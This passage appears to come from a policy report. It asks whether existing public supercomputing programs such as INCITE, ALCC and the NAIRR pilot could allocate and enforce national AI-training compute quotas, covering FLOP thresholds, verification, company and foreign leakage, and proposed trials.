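A legislature, or officials who answer to one, should decide how much of a national compute allowance goes to science. Reviewers shouldn't make that decision, just as they don't decide how much of Frontier goes to INCITE. Most of them would gain from a larger share, and they have no special knowledge of what companies, hospitals or the armed forces would lose.

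Whoever sets the cap would first have to decide whether ordinary simulation counts. Simulating a fusion device uses the same GPUs as training a language model but doesn't produce an AI system. Projects mainly about training large AI models hold about 11% of INCITE's node-hours for 2026. If the cap covered only AI training, INCITE might need an allowance for only that share, but a cap on all use of AI chips would cover nearly everything it supports.

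If simulations counted toward the share, astronomers would lose time because of a danger their work doesn't create. Limiting the share to AI training seems clearly better, provided that centers can check that projects described as simulations really are.

The share would also need regular revision. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, one FLOP two years into a three-year award would be worth nine at its start. If governments lowered the cap to compensate, they might have to break promises to teams mid-project. Annual renewals like INCITE's would help, because a program could promise three years of support but fix only the first year's quota. It is also uncertain how long such a system would last. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that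 it is still unclear which conditions should lead governments to relax their limits.

Small projects probably shouldn't need a quota. If runs below 10²² FLOP were exempt, a team could use about 8,000 H100-hours on a single run, at 35% efficiency, without applying for an allocation. A laboratory with 16 H100s could carry out 17 such runs a year. The exemption would spare many NAIRR pilot users new paperwork.

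People might split a large project into pieces small enough to be exempt. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that progress in distributed training, which combines chips in different places, may make even small clusters useful for large runs. A program would therefore need to detect when several small users were working together.

### Awarding the quota

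Once a government had fixed researchers' share, a program could review requests much as INCITE does now, but with requests measured in FLOP instead of node-hours. Each application would have to cover the team's computing from every source, because a quota based only on use at Oak Ridge would miss runs on a university cluster or a commercial cloud.

ACCESS already asks applicants for its largest allocations to describe the other computers they could use. Their answers would matter more under a quota. A team that could do equally good research with an existing model would have a weak case for training a new one, even if it had plenty of chips.

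The program would then need to decide whether the research was too dangerous to permit. None of the four programs has a standard test for this. Adding another score to the existing review would work badly, because a panel might give a project high marks for scientific impact on the grounds that the resulting model would be unusually capable. Different people would have to make a separate decision about danger, with the power to stop a project no matter how well it had scored.

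### What centers check about users and jobs

The supercomputing centers already check a good deal before and during a project. Many of these checks are meant to protect data, keep accounts or satisfy export rules, and they would have to do more under a quota.

| What is checked | Current practice | What a quota would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Institutions sign agreements; NAIRR teams list every member | One record of each person's computing on all machines |
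| Software and data | Applicants declare proprietary or export-controlled material | Training code, data and the planned size of each run |
| Amount | The center counts node-hours | A total in FLOP, including computing elsewhere |
| Purpose | Teams report on milestones | Checks that jobs match the declared purpose while they run |
| Penalty | Loss of access | Penalties that apply on every machine |

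Each institution signs a user agreement, and INCITE also requires applicants to identify sensitive information and provide their software's export-control classification number if it has one. This disclosure covers the intent and output of the research as well as the code, but the first check depends on applicants answering honestly.

Project leaders must also submit periodic reports, such as quarterly and year-end reports. The Department of Energy can suspend the computer access of ALCC users who break their terms-of-use agreements. According to Dahan and colleagues, some restricted federal facilities in the NAIRR pilot require applicants to state team members' citizenship.

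Scher and colleagues want much closer supervision. Before a run above 10²² FLOP, a developer would have to provide all the training code, access to all the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. During the run, the technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. Oak Ridge has specialists who could understand such material, but assessing it for danger would be new to them.

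Counting computing hours is the easiest part of checking compliance. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of computing among the things that inspectors can verify now or in the near future. It is harder to verify what the hours were used for. Researchers have used power records from Argonne's Polaris supercomputer to study how hard its GPUs work, and similar records might show that a supposed fluid simulation looked more like AI training. But a forbidden training run could look almost identical to a permitted one.

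### The case for using the existing programs

The strongest argument for giving this job to the existing programs is that they already do most of it. INCITE can assemble more than 100 reviewers from many fields, and its centers can test whether a request for half a million node-hours is reasonable. A new agency would have to recruit many of the same people, probably from the same laboratories.

The centers' meters are also well suited to enforcing a limit. They count every reserved node as used, so a team can't hide a large training run by claiming that most of its processors were idle. The center can stop the team's work by closing its account, whereas an inspector at a private data center would need the owner's cooperation or a court order.

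Using national centers would also make monitoring much easier, because inspectors would have a few large public machines to check instead of hundreds of university server rooms. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of AI computing is in large data centers that countries could declare to one another. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to detect facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but detection may fail for smaller ones.

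The NAIRR pilot already expects teams to make their results public. Lifland and colleagues propose a similar rule for companies, enforced by auditors, so that the auditors don't have to distinguish safety research from research that makes models more capable. With limited exceptions, companies would publish all code and outputs from the computing reserved for safety. Anyone could then look for violations, and companies would have less reason to use that computing to develop commercially valuable secrets. A public-science program could adopt the same rule fairly easily.

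### Computers the programs don't control

The strongest argument against the programs is that they have authority only over the computing they award. The user agreement covers only one center's machines, so INCITE can close an account on Frontier but can't make a university turn off its own GPUs or make Amazon disclose what a professor has rented.

A legislature could give a program wider powers, but this would change its relationship with researchers. A specialist who now helps a team get its software working might also have to report that team for a suspicious job. Teams might stop asking for help, which would hurt newcomers most. The law could let INCITE award the quota and have another agency do the inspections, as long as that agency could see INCITE's records.

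A refusal would also need better safeguards. INCITE's private rankings and narrow grounds for appeal may be acceptable for a free service, but someone who loses the right to use a university's own computer should be able to see the reasons and challenge them. Reviewers often disagree about which good proposal is best, so there would probably be many appeals.

The centers' current incentives would also work against a cap. Argonne gave projects on Polaris extra hours to help reach a usage target. That makes sense when idle time would otherwise be wasted, but under a cap the right decision might be to leave nodes idle. A center would need a separate quota account that it couldn't add to just because the machine had room.

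### No agreed test for dangerous research

Even a program with full legal authority would need a way to recognize dangerous work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in the full version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count computing as "capabilities" work if it makes AI any more capable, even if it also improves safety. They admit that the category is hard to define precisely. An academic team that finds a cheaper way to train medical models might be doing what a health agency wants while also helping someone build a more dangerous general model.

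Scher and colleagues use FLOP limits because they think nobody can confidently predict a new AI system's capabilities before training it. If they are right, a panel reading a proposal can't either. A FLOP limit is crude, but two inspectors should be able to agree whether a run exceeds it.

Publication would help only partly. If a company publishes everything from its reserved computing, outsiders can see whether it is secretly building a better product. But once a university publishes a dangerous method, nobody can take it back. Supporters of *AI 2040* want all AI research to be public, while Scher and colleagues want to prevent some of it. A program can't fully satisfy both, so a government would have to choose between them before reviewers could do their job.

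### Companies, donors and foreign teams

Companies have modest reasons to join academic computing projects today because they can buy more chips. Free hours are mainly useful to smaller firms or for unusually large simulations. Under a strict cap, a company that had used up its own allowance couldn't buy more. A university partner with a quota of 1 million Frontier node-hours could then give it about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training that it couldn't otherwise legally do.

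The current rules allow for this because the programs are open to company partners and ALCC lets those partners keep some results private. These rules did not create a loophole when the public was only lending out computers.

Dean and Larsen list the use of external computing among the evasions that worry them most, because it can happen without explicit deception. A company scientist might honestly believe that a university project was independent even as the company planned its next model around the results. One remedy would be to charge part of each joint project to the company's own quota. The program could also require partners to release the trained model and code instead of a "meaningful list" of results. Neither measure would stop a company from learning from published research, but its competitors could learn the same things.

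Donated computing creates a similar problem. If a cloud company's gift to the NAIRR pilot counted against its own quota, the company would probably give much less, since it could not sell or use the hours it donated. If the gift counted against the researchers' share, the company could run chips that the cap would otherwise keep idle. It might then offer plenty of computing but favor the projects most useful to its own business. The providers' seats on the pilot's matching committee would be hard to defend if the committee also granted legal permission to compute.

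If every country had its own allowance, a foreign team could use American quota through INCITE after its own country had run out. The United States could charge the project to the leader's home country, but that country would have to agree. A possible model is the Council of the EU's provision for gigafactories, which lets EuroHPC sign agreements with outside countries specifying which of their organizations may use the machines. Foreign teams would be less of a problem for the NAIRR pilot, because all its users must work in the United States.

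### Trials that could settle the main disagreements

Supporters and critics could test several of their disagreements before any government adopted a cap. The easiest to test is whether a quota is necessary. INCITE, ALCC and the NAIRR pilot could ask every AI project how many FLOP it used in its largest training run and in all its runs combined, including those on other computers. If only five teams in the country had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, a small exceptions committee could handle them, but if 500 had, the government would need something much closer to a full allocation program.

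A trial of danger reviews could use old proposals. Two panels of scientists and two of AI safety specialists could each judge the same 100 AI projects, including some that experts had altered to be more hazardous. If the panels mostly agreed and caught the altered projects, danger reviews might be workable. If two panels with the same training often reached opposite conclusions, the program should rely on fixed FLOP limits and publication rules instead.

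Centers could test their monitoring. With the approval of Argonne's management, volunteers could run 50 harmless AI training jobs on Polaris and disguise half of them as simulations. Staff would try to find the disguised jobs among several hundred real ones, first with the records they normally keep and then with access to the code. False alarms would matter as much as misses because each could interrupt legitimate research for days.

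Universities are less certain to let a national program monitor their own clusters. Ten universities could report all their GPU use for six months in return for extra time on a national machine, and an auditor would compare the reports with scheduler logs and electricity use. The volunteers would probably be more cooperative than average, so if even they couldn't produce reliable records, a wider system would be unlikely to work.

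Leakage to companies is the hardest problem to test, since companies have no reason to evade a cap that doesn't exist. ALCC could still learn something by requiring company partners in one round to release every trained model and all the code behind it. If most withdrew, that would suggest they valued the private results more than the shared research. The program could also pay former AI company managers to invent ways around the rules and see how many of these an auditor caught. Companies facing a real cap would have much more money at stake and years to practice, so a good result in this trial would be only mildly reassuring.
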